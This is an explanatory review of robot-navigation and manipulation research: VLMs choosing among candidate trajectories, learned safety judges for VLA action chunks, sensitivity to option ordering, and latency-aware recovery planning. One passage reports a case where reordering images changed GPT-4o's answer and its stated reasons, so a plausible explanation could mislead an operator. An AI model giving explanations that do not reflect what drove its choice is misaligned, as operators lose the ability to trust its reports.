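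| Planner's own score | 1.64 m | 4.88 m |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.77 m | 4.43 m |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.81 m | 4.12 m |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.27 m | 3.33 m |

Three of the smaller models did worse than the planner, so adding a VLM can make a robot's choices worse even in the scenes where it should help.

The selectors with a low ADE chose trajectories that made more progress (last column). ADE compares positions at matching times, so it penalises a trajectory on the correct route if the robot drives it too slowly. Gemini 3 Flash's choices ended 1.28 metres closer to the goal than the planner's. If two straight trajectories end 1.28 metres apart, their 20 matching points are 0.67 metres apart on average, which is more than the entire 0.48-metre improvement in ADE.

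Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing faster trajectories, closer to the human's speed, rather than better routes. The directions of the chosen trajectories are consistent with this, since on average no VLM's choices aimed closer to the goal than the planner's did. But the best direction isn't always straight toward the goal, and Peng and colleagues show cases where the VLM clearly took a better route. In one, the planner drifted toward the edge of the sidewalk while the VLM kept to the middle, which cut the ADE by 2.5 metres. These cases were picked as examples of where the VLM helps most, so they don't show how common such improvements are. Measuring only the sideways distance from the human's path would separate the effect of route from that of speed.

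### How much to show the model

Peng and colleagues tested lists of different lengths on 1,412 of the hard scenes. The VLM chose better as the list grew from 6 trajectories to 18, after which the improvement levelled off. Beyond about 24, extra trajectory lines only cluttered the image. A longer list also weakens the worst-case safety bound, so there seems to be little reason to use more than 18 trajectories on this robot.

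Hiding the planner's scores helped the VLM choose better. When it could see them, it tended to follow the planner's ranking, which defeats the purpose of asking it. Hiding the goal also helped, which is more surprising because a robot at a fork needs to know which way to go. The prompt Peng and colleagues published hides the scores but still explains a goal marker and lists each trajectory's progress toward the goal.

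Adding one or two earlier camera frames made the choices slightly worse, even though these frames show which way a pedestrian is walking. Peng and colleagues suggest that the current frame already contains what the VLM needs for its part of the task.

### An earlier result with GPT-4V

In 2024, Song and colleagues tested their lidar-based system, VL-TGS, with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. They chose four situations where lidar alone guides a robot poorly: a path beside a flower bed, a sidewalk with a curb, a crosswalk, and a corner with the goal hidden behind a building. They used 20 camera frames and repeated each test five times.

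One measure was the share of a path's points that lay on drivable ground. Another was the Fréchet distance from a path driven by a human. If two people walk, one along each path, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest rope that could connect them the whole way. It depends on the largest separation between the walkers, whereas ADE averages the distance between the paths over all points.

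| Method | Flower bed | Curb | Crosswalk | Corner | Average Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-TGS: lidar-based list, VLM chooses | 87% | 90% | 87% | 78% | 7.0 m |
| MTG: lidar-based list, distance to the goal decides | 58% | 67% | 62% | 45% | 8.8 m |
| PIVOT: random arrows, VLM chooses | 65% | 80% | 77% | 69% | 9.1 m |
| CoNVOI: VLM chooses numbered spots to drive through | 81% | 76% | 86% | 88% | 11.9 m |

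MTG and VL-TGS use the same kind of path generator, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the selector. The average share of drivable points was 58% for MTG and 86% for VL-TGS, which uses a VLM to choose the path. PIVOT also used a VLM but chose from a poor list of paths, and it averaged 72%. Both the list and the selector seem to matter.

Song and colleagues summarise the result as a 20.81% improvement in drivability, which is the average of the relative gains over five other methods, some of them weak. The gain over CoNVOI, the strongest of the five, was about 3%, and CoNVOI did better at the corner. Song and colleagues point out that CoNVOI's paths have only two scored points, so they have fewer chances to land somewhere bad.

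A more serious problem is that the map of drivable ground also came from lidar. Song and colleagues explain that lidar has trouble with short grass, curbs and low flower beds, so the map may have missed some of the mistakes the VLM was meant to prevent. They also ran ablations that replaced either the generator or the selector, but they give only example images, not scores.

A real robot drove a route of about 100 metres once with each method. VL-TGS needed the fewest human interventions, with four, compared with eight for MTG and 13 for CoNVOI. Four interventions in 100 metres is still a lot, and a single run with each method is weak evidence of a difference between them.

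### Does the numbering affect the choice?

A good selector should pick the same path however the paths are numbered. None of the three groups reports testing this by renumbering the paths in a picture, but other researchers have found that the order of the options affects many models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, reversed the list of options in questions about images. Four Qwen models with 2 to 8 billion parameters changed 3.5% to 36% of their answers on most question sets, and 30% to 45% on a set of difficult exam questions. Reversing longer lists changed more answers. On the same 300 questions, 7% to 9% of answers changed with eight options and 10% to 13% with 16, the number of options the harbour vessel's model has.

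Larger models are less sensitive to the order of the options, but it still affects them. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave 18 models each question with its options in six different orders. ChatGPT 5.5 gave more than one answer to 9% of the questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1 to 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 to 13%. The smallest open model did so for 79%. Models can also change their answers when the order stays the same, so Paruchuri and colleagues repeated some questions without reordering the options. For the two Gemini models they checked, variation between repeats explained only part of the changes.

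Only some models show this effect. In *DistortBench* (2026), a test of whether VLMs can identify image distortions, most models spread their answers fairly evenly over positions A to D, except Qwen2-VL 7B, which strongly favoured C and D.

These studies use written options, and drawing the options as lines on a photograph adds further sources of error. The closest evidence comes from *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025), which tested nine VLMs on questions about marked points in images. Changing the size, shape or colour of the markers, or the position of their labels, shifted accuracy by up to 13%. Switching from red to blue markers changed which model ranked first, so the colour of the lines could lead a robot's designer to pick the wrong VLM.

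A preference for certain numbers would be especially problematic on the sidewalk robot because its labels are the numbers of the planner's fixed anchors, so a VLM that favoured 14 would also tend to steer one way. Zhang found the same problem in a set of satellite images where every question listed the same land types in the same order, so the test could not show whether a model favoured the position or the answer. The VLM chose 14 at both the junction and the straight stretch. That alone does not prove a bias towards the number, but shuffling the labels would be an easy check.

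The model's explanation won't necessarily reveal the problem. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a case where rearranging the images changed both GPT-4o's answer and its stated reasons. An operator ashore could easily take a sensible explanation as support for a choice that depended on the numbering.

The standard remedy is to ask about every rotation of the list and average the results. Suppose a model's score for option i in position j is

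cᵢ + bⱼ

where cᵢ reflects how good the option looks and bⱼ how much the model likes the position. Over a full set of rotations, every option occupies every position once, so its average score is cᵢ plus the average of all the b's. That average is the same for every option and can't affect which one wins. Real models follow this formula only roughly. In Zhang's tests with the Qwen models, averaging made reversals change fewer answers, by a factor of between 1.1 and 6.6, and it usually raised accuracy slightly. Asking about each option separately also removes the effect of order, but it usually lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model could no longer compare the options.

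Rotating 16 labels would take 16 queries, which is a lot for a large model in the cloud. In the harbour tests, Christensen and colleagues queried the model three times with the same numbered picture, so a preference for one number could decide all three votes. Shuffling the numbers before each query, and counting votes by line instead of by number, would make that much less likely without any extra queries.

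## Can the candidates come from the robot's own learned policy?

In most of the systems so far, a planner or a hand-built library supplies the candidates, but a VLA can supply them too. Many VLAs produce an action chunk by starting from random noise and refining it, so the same image and instruction can give a different chunk each time. Software can therefore sample 16 chunks, have a second model score them, and execute the one with the best score.

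The selector again chooses one candidate from a short list, but the candidates are chunks that the VLA generated and no gate has tested. If all 16 chunks would knock over a glass, the robot will knock it over whichever chunk the selector picks. Any gain in safety has to come from the second model, here called the judge.

### RoboMonkey and its successors

Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, built an early system of this kind for robot arms. At each step, the software

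1. samples a few actions from a VLA,
2. fits a bell-shaped distribution to their movements and takes a majority vote on whether the gripper should be open,
3. draws 16 new actions from that distribution, which is cheaper than running the VLA 16 times, and
4. has a fine-tuned VLM score each action, then executes the highest-scoring one.

The judge learned from 20 million pairs of actions. In each pair, the "better" action was the one closer to the demonstrator's, so the judge learned about safety only indirectly. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the system succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for the VLA alone.

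Kwok and colleagues also measured how close the best of k samples comes to the demonstrated action. The error, or distance between the two, roughly follows e = a·kᵇ, where b is negative. For one VLA, 10,000 samples cut this error by 59%. If the formula held over the whole range, each doubling of k would cut the error by only 6% or 7%. These figures describe coverage, because they assume a perfect judge that always finds the closest action.

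Later systems changed the list of candidates or the judge that scores them. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a VLM rephrase the instruction in several ways and sampled actions for each version. This covered good actions better than repeated sampling with one wording. Their judge scores how well an action matches the instruction, which again is not a measure of safety.

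The judge can be small. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained one with fewer than a million parameters on the successes and failures of the VLA's earlier attempts. It chose between two chunks at a time and raised successes on a real arm from 67 to 101 out of 150. In simulation the gain was smaller, from 78.8% to 82.3%, and neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6 did better as a judge.

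All these results measure task success, but a robot can do damage while completing its task. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested π0.5, a widely used VLA, on a set of simulated tasks. The model completed 88% of them, but only 70.5% of its episodes were free of safety violations.

### What a perfect judge can do

To find out how good a judge must be to make the robot safer, Bolla first tested the best possible judge, an exact copy of the simulation in which the robot was working. The VLA produces half-second chunks of ten actions. The robot executes five actions from a chunk and then chooses again. An episode counts as unsafe if the arm pushes an object that isn't part of the task more than 5 mm, exerts more than 200 newtons, hits itself, or tilts a carried object too far.

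At each decision, the filter works as follows:

1. Simulate the VLA's first chunk. If it breaks no rule, execute it.
2. Otherwise, simulate 15 more chunks and pick the one with the fewest predicted violations.
3. If all 16 would break a rule, also simulate two fallback motions: lifting the gripper about 2 cm, and lifting it while moving away from the nearest uninvolved object. Execute one of these if it would cause fewer violations.

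Bolla ran each episode with and without the filter, using the same layout and the same random noise. LIBERO-10 is another name for LIBERO-Long. LIBERO-Spatial has shorter tasks, and LIBERO-Plus adds disturbances to both.

| VLA | Tasks | Pairs of episodes | Made safe | Made unsafe | Gain in safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 46 | 0 | 11.5 points |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 200 | 50 | 3 | 23.5 points |
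| π0-FAST | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 64 | 1 | 12.6 points |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 500 | 122 | 7 | 23.0 points |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 74 | 0 | 14.8 points |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus, Spatial | 210 | 33 | 0 | 15.7 points |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus, 10 | 210 | 55 | 1 | 25.7 points |

These are large gains, and the filter rarely made an episode worse. With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the success rate fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62% to 81.5%.

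Even with perfect prediction, the share of safe episodes for π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 rose from 40.4% to only 63.4%. One likely reason is that the filter checks just half a second ahead, so it can miss the dead ends that the induction argument's second condition rules out.

### Detecting danger is easier than choosing

A real robot has no exact copy of the world to experiment on, so a learned model would have to replace the simulator. Bolla trained six such models, called critics, on 46,202 simulated decisions. Five receive a candidate chunk and information about the scene, and estimate the probability that the chunk will break a rule. The sixth receives only the state of the scene.

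The usual measure for such a model is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

On new layouts, the five critics that see the chunk did barely better than chance when Bolla compared only the 16 candidates at a single decision, with average AUROCs between 0.551 and 0.560. Their AUROCs were higher, between 0.778 and 0.864, when Bolla pooled all the decisions.

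A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a robot arm faces two situations, with ten candidate chunks in each:

| Situation | Unsafe chunks | Safe chunks | Risk score for every chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty table | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Table full of glasses | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

This critic scores only the table, not the chunks. The 10 unsafe and 10 safe chunks make 100 pairs of one unsafe and one safe chunk. In 81 pairs, the unsafe chunk comes from the full table and the safe one from the empty table, so the critic ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both chunks come from the same table and tie. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, which adds 9. The critic gets the last pair wrong, so its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

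At the table full of glasses, however, all ten chunks have the same score, so the critic has to choose at random and picks the safe chunk one time in ten.

Bolla's sixth critic is a real example of this. It was never given a chunk, yet it scored 0.864, as high as any of the other critics, so the pooled score mostly measured how dangerous the situation was. When the first chunk was unsafe and at least one other was safe, the best critic picked a safe chunk 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick.

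Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. One of them, Cosmos Policy, generates video of what will happen next. Its predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm for assuming that the objects wouldn't move.

The same caution applies to Zhong and colleagues' collision predictor, which has a pooled AUROC of 0.88. They planned an offline test of whether it picks better candidates but didn't run it. But their learned ranking halved collisions in simulation, perhaps because their candidates came from several sources and were easier to tell apart.

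### Few decisions teach a critic to rank

Bolla's critics may also have had too little useful training data. A critic can learn to rank only from decisions that have both safe and unsafe candidates, and just 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) had both. Neither a loss designed for ranking nor giving those decisions more weight helped, but adding more distinct decisions of this kind improved the ranking slightly.

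Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiVeR*, found a similar imbalance in training for task success. While an arm moves through free space, all the VLA's samples are much alike, and it hardly matters which one the robot executes. Just before a grasp they differ, and the choice can decide the outcome. DiVeR measures the disagreement u between samples at each moment, standardises it within the episode, and gives that moment a training weight of

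w = exp(β·(u − mean)/standard deviation)

where β sets how strongly disagreement counts. On simulated kitchen tasks with π0.5, a judge trained this way raised success to 54.7%, compared with 50.6% for a judge trained with equal weights. Picking a sample at random gave 44.1%, about the same as the 43.1% for taking a single sample.

This suggests that a better training method can improve a judge. But Park and colleagues trained their judge to recognise success, and Bolla lists the method as untested for safety.

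### Sometimes no sample is safe

A better judge can help only if the list contains a safe chunk. In 43% of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where π0.5's first chunk was unsafe, all 64 samples were unsafe. On LIBERO-10, the figure was 44%.

If each sample had even a 5% chance of being safe, independently of the others, all 64 would be unsafe less than 4% of the time. At many of these decisions, the VLA must have had almost no chance of producing a safe chunk. The samples come from the same model given the same scene, so they tend to contain the same mistake. Going from 16 samples to 64 reduced the number of decisions without a safe option by only a quarter.

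Sampling again worked much better after the robot held its arm still or moved it. Bolla examined 106 decisions at which all 16 chunks were unsafe. Sampling again immediately with fresh noise produced a safe chunk at 6% of them, compared with 66% after holding the arm still and 76% after moving it.

This helps explain why the two simple fallback motions mattered so much. Bolla tested π0.5 with each part of the filter alone, which gives approximately these gains in safe episodes:

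| Version | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full filter | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Choice among 16 samples, no fallbacks | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |
| Fallbacks only, no other samples | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |

When fallbacks were available, choosing among the VLA's other samples added little to safety. The differences in the last comparison are small enough to be due to chance. Choosing among the samples may have helped the robot complete its tasks, since success on LIBERO-10 fell by 5 points with the full filter and by 7 with fallbacks only. Bolla didn't run this comparison for the other two VLAs. The fallback-only version also still relied on the perfect simulator to recognise an unsafe chunk.

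### Millimetres and seconds

Bolla shifted the objects in the copied simulation by small random amounts to find out how accurate a replacement for the simulator would have to be. With a median error of 2.35 mm on LIBERO-Spatial, the filter could still detect when the first chunk was unsafe (AUROC 0.95). But when a safe alternative existed, the filter found one only 61% of the time, down from 100%.

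In full episodes, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss came from the test itself, because a shifted object can look as if the arm has already pushed it too far, so the filter can't flag a new push.

A neural network that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm on uninvolved objects, but its largest errors were much bigger, especially on the objects the robot was handling. Using its estimates preserved 6.5 points less of the safety gain than applying random shifts of about the same median size. Accurate geometry alone isn't enough, because a 10% error in friction hurt the choice on LIBERO-10 more than a position error of 9.42 mm.

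The filter was also too slow for the robot, which needs a new decision every 0.25 seconds. On an ordinary eight-core server, it took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the first chunk was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it wasn't. Bolla's results therefore show what perfect prediction could achieve in simulation, and no existing robot could run this filter as it stands.

### Judging an action by the futures it leaves open

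Looking half a second ahead can miss a move that is harmless now but leads nowhere. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, derived a score that includes the rest of the task. For a candidate a, the ideal score is

S(a) = log π(a) + β·R(a) − λ·C(a) + log Z(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the VLA gives to the action, R(a) and C(a) are its immediate reward and safety cost, and β and λ set how much these count. Z(a) is the "feasible-future mass". To define it, imagine letting the same VLA carry on after action a many times over, and write R′ and C′ for the reward and cost of each continuation. Then

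Z(a) = E[ 1{task completed safely} · exp(β·R′ − λ·C′) ]

where the term in curly brackets is 1 if the task ends safely and successfully and 0 otherwise. If β and λ are both zero, Z(a) is simply the probability that the VLA will finish the task safely after doing a.

An action with Z(a) = 0 is a dead end and scores minus infinity. A dead end here means that this particular VLA would never finish safely from there, although another controller might. The gate in the induction argument uses a different standard. A robot standing still in a corner satisfies that gate forever, but Nguyen and colleagues count it as being in a dead end if its VLA can't find the way out.

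Their example has four actions. The last column multiplies the VLA's probability by the chance of finishing safely.

| Action | VLA's probability | Safe at this moment | Chance of finishing safely | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Dead end | 8/27 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable route | 2/27 | yes | 1/4 | 0.5/27 |
| Reliable route | 1/27 | yes | 1 | 1/27 |

The VLA assigns the highest probability to the unsafe shortcut. A check of immediate safety removes the shortcut, leaving the dead end as the most probable candidate. Selecting by the ideal score gives the reliable route, which has the lowest probability under the VLA.

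A robot can't compute Z(a) exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues use a much simpler rule. The rule applies only after an alarm, for instance when the VLA is about to repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision. It compares the VLA's sampled action with the VLA's 12 most likely actions. In place of log Z(a), it uses a small bonus for moves such as turning, minus penalties for repeating recent actions. A separate term penalises recent collisions and failed retries.

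They tested this rule on three kinds of task in simulated homes, with a standard and a safety-trained version of the VLA for each:

| Task and VLA | Mean safety cost, VLA alone | With the rule | Reduction | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 1.66 | 1.63 | 1.9% | none |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 0.40 | 0.34 | 14.1% | +0.6 points |
| Find an object, standard | 7.97 | 3.39 | 57.5% | −2.5 points |
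| Find an object, safety-trained | 1.12 | 0.86 | 23.7% | none |
| Fetch, standard | 15.05 | 10.78 | 28.4% | +2.3 points |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 3.47 | 3.01 | 13.3% | −1.2 points |

The safety cost fell in all six settings with little loss of success. This is hard to achieve because a robot can avoid safety costs by giving up early. A comparison method that penalised risk at every step reduced the safety cost by 36% to 88%, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points.

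However, the results provide little evidence for or against the theory. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the term that stands in for log Z(a), the changes in cost were small enough to be due to chance in every setting. In the standard object-finding task, success was 3 points higher without the term. Most of the improvement probably came from the alarm and the penalties for failed retries, which are useful because they stop the robot from repeating a failed move, but this doesn't require predicting the future.

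They also tried estimating each action's outcome directly in a simulator. Once per episode, the software ran four continuations for each of up to three actions and picked the action that most often led to a safe finish. The share of fetch tasks completed without any safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more tasks out of 172. Four continuations give only a rough estimate, because an action that leads to a safe finish 30% of the time would fail in all four about a quarter of the time.

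### A small judge for a driving model

Driving trajectories may be easier to judge, because each one covers several seconds and the main dangers are collisions and leaving the road. *AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) added a judge to Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters. The VLA generates eight new trajectories for each decision, whereas planners with a fixed vocabulary score the same list every time.

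The judge has only 1.7 million parameters because it reuses the VLA's work. While generating the trajectories, the VLA computes an internal summary of the scene, a list of 4,096 numbers. The judge combines this summary with each trajectory and predicts a collision risk c, an off-road risk o and an overall score. Software removes trajectory i if some other trajectory j has

cⱼ ≤ cᵢ and oⱼ ≤ oᵢ

with at least one of the two strictly lower. It then picks the remaining trajectory with the highest score. On average, about two of the eight remain.

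Wang and colleagues trained the judge on simulated outcomes and tested it on scenes left out of training. In total, they used 525 scenes with three decisions each, and simulated all 12,600 trajectories to see how each ended.

| Selector | Collision at fault or off the road | Picked a best trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| First trajectory (the VLA's default) | 6.41% | 23.9% |
| Random trajectory | 6.10% | 23.8% |
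| AlpaSafe | 4.93% | 34.8% |

The judge lowered the rate of collisions and road departures by about a quarter. It took less than a millisecond and ran no simulations when choosing.

A version of the judge that received zeros instead of the scene summary still picked a best trajectory 34.5% of the time, and its rate of collisions and road departures was about 5.65%. Roughly half of the safety gain over the default therefore didn't depend on the scene. The judge had presumably learned which trajectory shapes tend to end badly. Bolla's sixth critic, by contrast, received the scene but not the action, so it couldn't rank candidates at all.

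Wang and colleagues call their results exploratory because they adopted the rule for removing trajectories after analysing earlier results on the same scenes. The test also covers only single decisions, so it doesn't show what would happen if the judge chose repeatedly during a drive.

### What a check adds that more samples don't

AlpaSafe's rule compares the trajectories' risks only with each other. Suppose the first of three trajectories has a 2% risk of collision and a 6% risk of going off-road, the second has risks of 5% and 1%, and the third has risks of 6% and 7%. The rule removes only the third. It would do the same if all the risks were ten times as high, and the car would still follow one of the other two. At least one trajectory always remains, and "stop" isn't among the options.

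A gate applies a fixed standard instead, so it can reject the whole list and trigger the fallback. Bolla's ablation suggests that this matters a lot. It includes a fallback-only version, in which the simulator tests one chunk and the robot tries something else if the chunk fails. This version is essentially a gate with a fallback, and it provided most of the safety gain. It lacks the guarantee because it doesn't check that the robot can still recover afterwards, and because the robot executes the least bad option when nothing passes.

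More samples can also make an imperfect judge more likely to pick an unsafe chunk. Suppose a judge overrates one unsafe chunk in 50 so badly that it beats every safe one. If half the samples are unsafe and the errors are independent, the judge picks such a chunk in 4% of decisions with four samples and 48% with 64. In practice, longer lists can still help. Park and colleagues' success rate with one VLA rose from 84.0% with four samples to 89.3% with 32. But they measured completed tasks, and an average improvement is weaker evidence of safety when a single bad choice can injure someone.

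Designers can also combine the two approaches, as Zhong and colleagues do by ranking candidates behind a shield. But a gate's tests are hard to write for robot arms. An arm has to touch things to do its job, so the gate can't forbid contact. It would have to predict how hard the gripper will press and what it will push. Bolla tried a simple rule of preferring chunks that stay away from other objects, but it ranked them no better than the critics did. A delivery robot or a ferry mostly has to keep its distance, so its gate can require tens of centimetres of clearance or more, and an error of a few millimetres doesn't matter.

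## How can a model that takes seconds guide a robot that keeps moving?

GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the best selector in the harbour test, took about 16 seconds to pick a trajectory. A vessel moving at 1 knot covers about 8 metres in that time. The fastest model in the sidewalk test answered in 1.7 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 24 metres before the answer arrived.

Driving slowly only partly solves the problem, because other things keep moving too. In the field trial by Peng and colleagues, the median answer took 2.7 seconds. The robot's top speed was 0.5 m/s, so it moved at most 1.4 metres in that time, but a cyclist at 5 m/s would move 13.5 metres.

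### Where the seconds go

A language model writes its text in tokens (words or pieces of words), one after another, so longer text takes longer. Many current models also write out reasoning before the answer, which the user doesn't see. Peng and colleagues list the tokens in the prompt, in the visible answer and in total. Subtracting the first two numbers from the total gives the length of the hidden reasoning:

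| Model | Visible answer | Hidden reasoning | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 85 tokens | 7 tokens | 1.7 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 tokens | 3,151 tokens | 8.1 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 tokens | 2,150 tokens | 13.2 s |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 73 tokens | 1,397 tokens | 14.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48 tokens | none | 2.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43 tokens | none | 11.8 s |

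GPT-5 Mini generated about 1,000 tokens in 16.6 seconds, and GPT-5 Nano generated about 2,700 in 22.0 seconds. Most of these tokens were probably hidden reasoning, since the other models' answers were short.

The clearest comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite. They received prompts of the same length and gave answers of nearly the same length, but Flash took 11.5 seconds longer. Its visible answer made up only 4% of the tokens it generated, so most of its time must have gone into hidden reasoning. That reasoning brought little benefit, since Flash's ADE was 1.20 metres and Flash Lite's was 1.21.

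A model can also be slow without hidden reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote none and still took 11.8 seconds to generate 43 tokens, probably because of its size and the servers it ran on.

In the harbour study, longer response times also brought little improvement. Christensen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 took 5.7 seconds per answer and scored 0.830 on scene descriptions. GPT-5 scored 0.866 but took 30 seconds at its medium setting and 59 at its high setting. The difference in scores is within the margin of error of about ±0.06. When choosing a line, GPT-5 took 6.7 seconds at its minimal setting, less than half its time at the low setting, and made acceptable choices in only three fewer of the 40 scenes.

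The model's response time is also only part of a robot's reaction time. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), which measures a small model on a drone's own computer, lists further delays from camera exposure, data transfer, the flight controller's schedule, and the response of the motors and airframe. Running a model in the cloud adds network delay. On the sidewalk robot's 4G connection, answers from the same model took between 1.7 and 4.5 seconds.

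The simplest remedy is for the robot to stop and wait for the model's answer. *TIC-VLA* (2026) includes a baseline that does this. The answers always match the robot's current position, but the robot keeps stopping. A robot that drove for 4 seconds and then waited 2.7 seconds would stand still 40% of the time.

### Asking only after an alarm

Most of the time, a robot doesn't need a slow model. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a drone controller built on this basis.

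AESOP's fast detector works like the harbour vessel's alarm, which was adapted from it. It compares each observation with a record of ordinary ones. If the observation is unusual, the software queries a language model, which chooses whether the drone should carry on or go to one of several recovery regions, such as an empty field.

The detector took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer, while GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 19 seconds in the cloud. A detector with 110 million parameters was also more accurate than GPT-4 at classifying written descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter as ordinary or unusual, with 93% correct compared with 86%. The detector had an advantage in that test because its record covered nearly everything ordinary.

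That advantage shrinks in new surroundings. In simulated driving, a detector that compared camera images raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes. When Sinha and colleagues removed those scenes' routes from its record, the rate rose to 57%. The same change raised the rate from 5% to 19% for a detector that compared text descriptions.

### Keeping the options open

The model's answer is useful only if the drone can still carry it out. AESOP ensures this through model predictive control, in which the software plans some seconds ahead, executes the first step, and plans again.

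At every step, the software plans several trajectories of T steps each. Trajectory 0 is the nominal one, toward the drone's goal. For each recovery region Rᵢ in a chosen set Y, there is also a trajectory i that ends in that region. Write xⁱ(k) for the state that trajectory i reaches after k steps and uⁱ(k) for the command it gives there. With C as the cost of the nominal trajectory, such as its distance from the landing site, the problem is to

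minimise C(x⁰, u⁰)

under these conditions for all i and j in Y:

1. Every trajectory, including the nominal one, starts at the drone's current state, obeys its dynamics and stays within all known constraints.
2. xⁱ(T + 1) ∈ Rᵢ, so trajectory i ends in its recovery region.
3. uⁱ(0) = u⁰(0), so the first command of the nominal trajectory is also the first command of every recovery trajectory.
4. uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for the first K steps, so all recovery trajectories begin with the same K steps.

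K is an upper bound on the time the language model needs to answer. Condition 3 keeps the recovery regions in Y reachable after each ordinary step toward the goal. After an alarm, the drone flies the shared part of the recovery trajectories, which separate only after K steps, when the language model should have answered.

Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s toward a fork 6 metres ahead, with a recovery region down each branch. If K is 1.5 seconds, the robot covers 3 metres before the answer arrives and can still take either branch. If K is 4.3 seconds, the robot would be 2.6 metres past the fork when the answer arrives, so a plan that satisfies condition 4 has to average 1.4 m/s or less. The conditions therefore make the robot slow down without a separate rule.

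Sinha and colleagues prove that if this problem has a solution at the start, and the model always answers within K steps, then

- the drone never violates a known constraint,
- at least one recovery region is always reachable, and
- if the model chooses a region after an alarm, the drone is in it within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

The proof is also by induction, and it requires that the drone can stay in a recovery region once it is there, as it can after landing. If a set of recovery trajectories is valid, removing the step the drone has just flown and adding one more step inside each region gives a valid set for the next moment. While the drone waits for an answer, the software instead shortens T and K by one at each step, so the rest of the old plan remains a solution.

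The trajectories are checked only against known constraints. If the alarm is about a flock of birds and the software has no constraint for birds, the shared part of the trajectories may lead into the flock. The theorem also guarantees only one reachable region before an alarm, so the model can choose where to go only if several are reachable, as was usually the case in the experiments.

### A drone that budgets for the delay

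Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. The drone planned 4 seconds ahead, and K was 1.5 seconds. They counted how often it reached the region that the language model had chosen:

| Controller | Reached the chosen region |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the model answers | 15% |
| Always keeps recovery plans, but ignores the delay | 23% |
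| AESOP | 100% |

The perfect score mostly confirms that the software works, since the theorem guarantees success when answers arrive within K, as the simulated ones did. The 23% result is more informative, because that controller had valid recovery plans when the alarm came but continued its normal flight until the model answered. In one example, the model chose a field that had been reachable at the time of the alarm, but by the time it answered, the drone had flown too far to land there.

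Neither of the other controllers slowed down after the alarm. A drone that hovered until the answer came might have done much better than 23%, and testing one would have shown how much the shared trajectories add.

To set K for a real drone, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Answers took 3.1 seconds on average and 95% arrived within 4.3 seconds, so they set K to 4.3 seconds. In the demonstration flights, every answer arrived in time. The drone diverted to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and flew to a holding zone when both were occupied. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the alarm, the drone slowed down, then landed normally after the model classified the keyboard as harmless.

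At that setting, however, about one answer in 20 would arrive after the guarantee has expired, and the paper leaves how to handle a timeout to future work. The software could reasonably pick a recovery trajectory itself if the model hasn't answered after K steps, when all of them are still available. The drone might then land in a worse place than the model would have chosen, but it would still satisfy the known constraints.

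A slower model requires a longer shared part. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning averaged 19 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4, so K would have to be well over 20 seconds. A drone that can hover could delay its choice of trajectory for that long, but a car approaching a motorway exit couldn't.

### Fixing the options in place and moving slowly

Christensen and colleagues adopted AESOP's alarm but not its planner. Their software fixes the candidate lines to the water, which corrects for the vessel's own drift while the model responds. This works if the rest of the scene stays still, as with a fire on a moored boat or a "keep out" sign.

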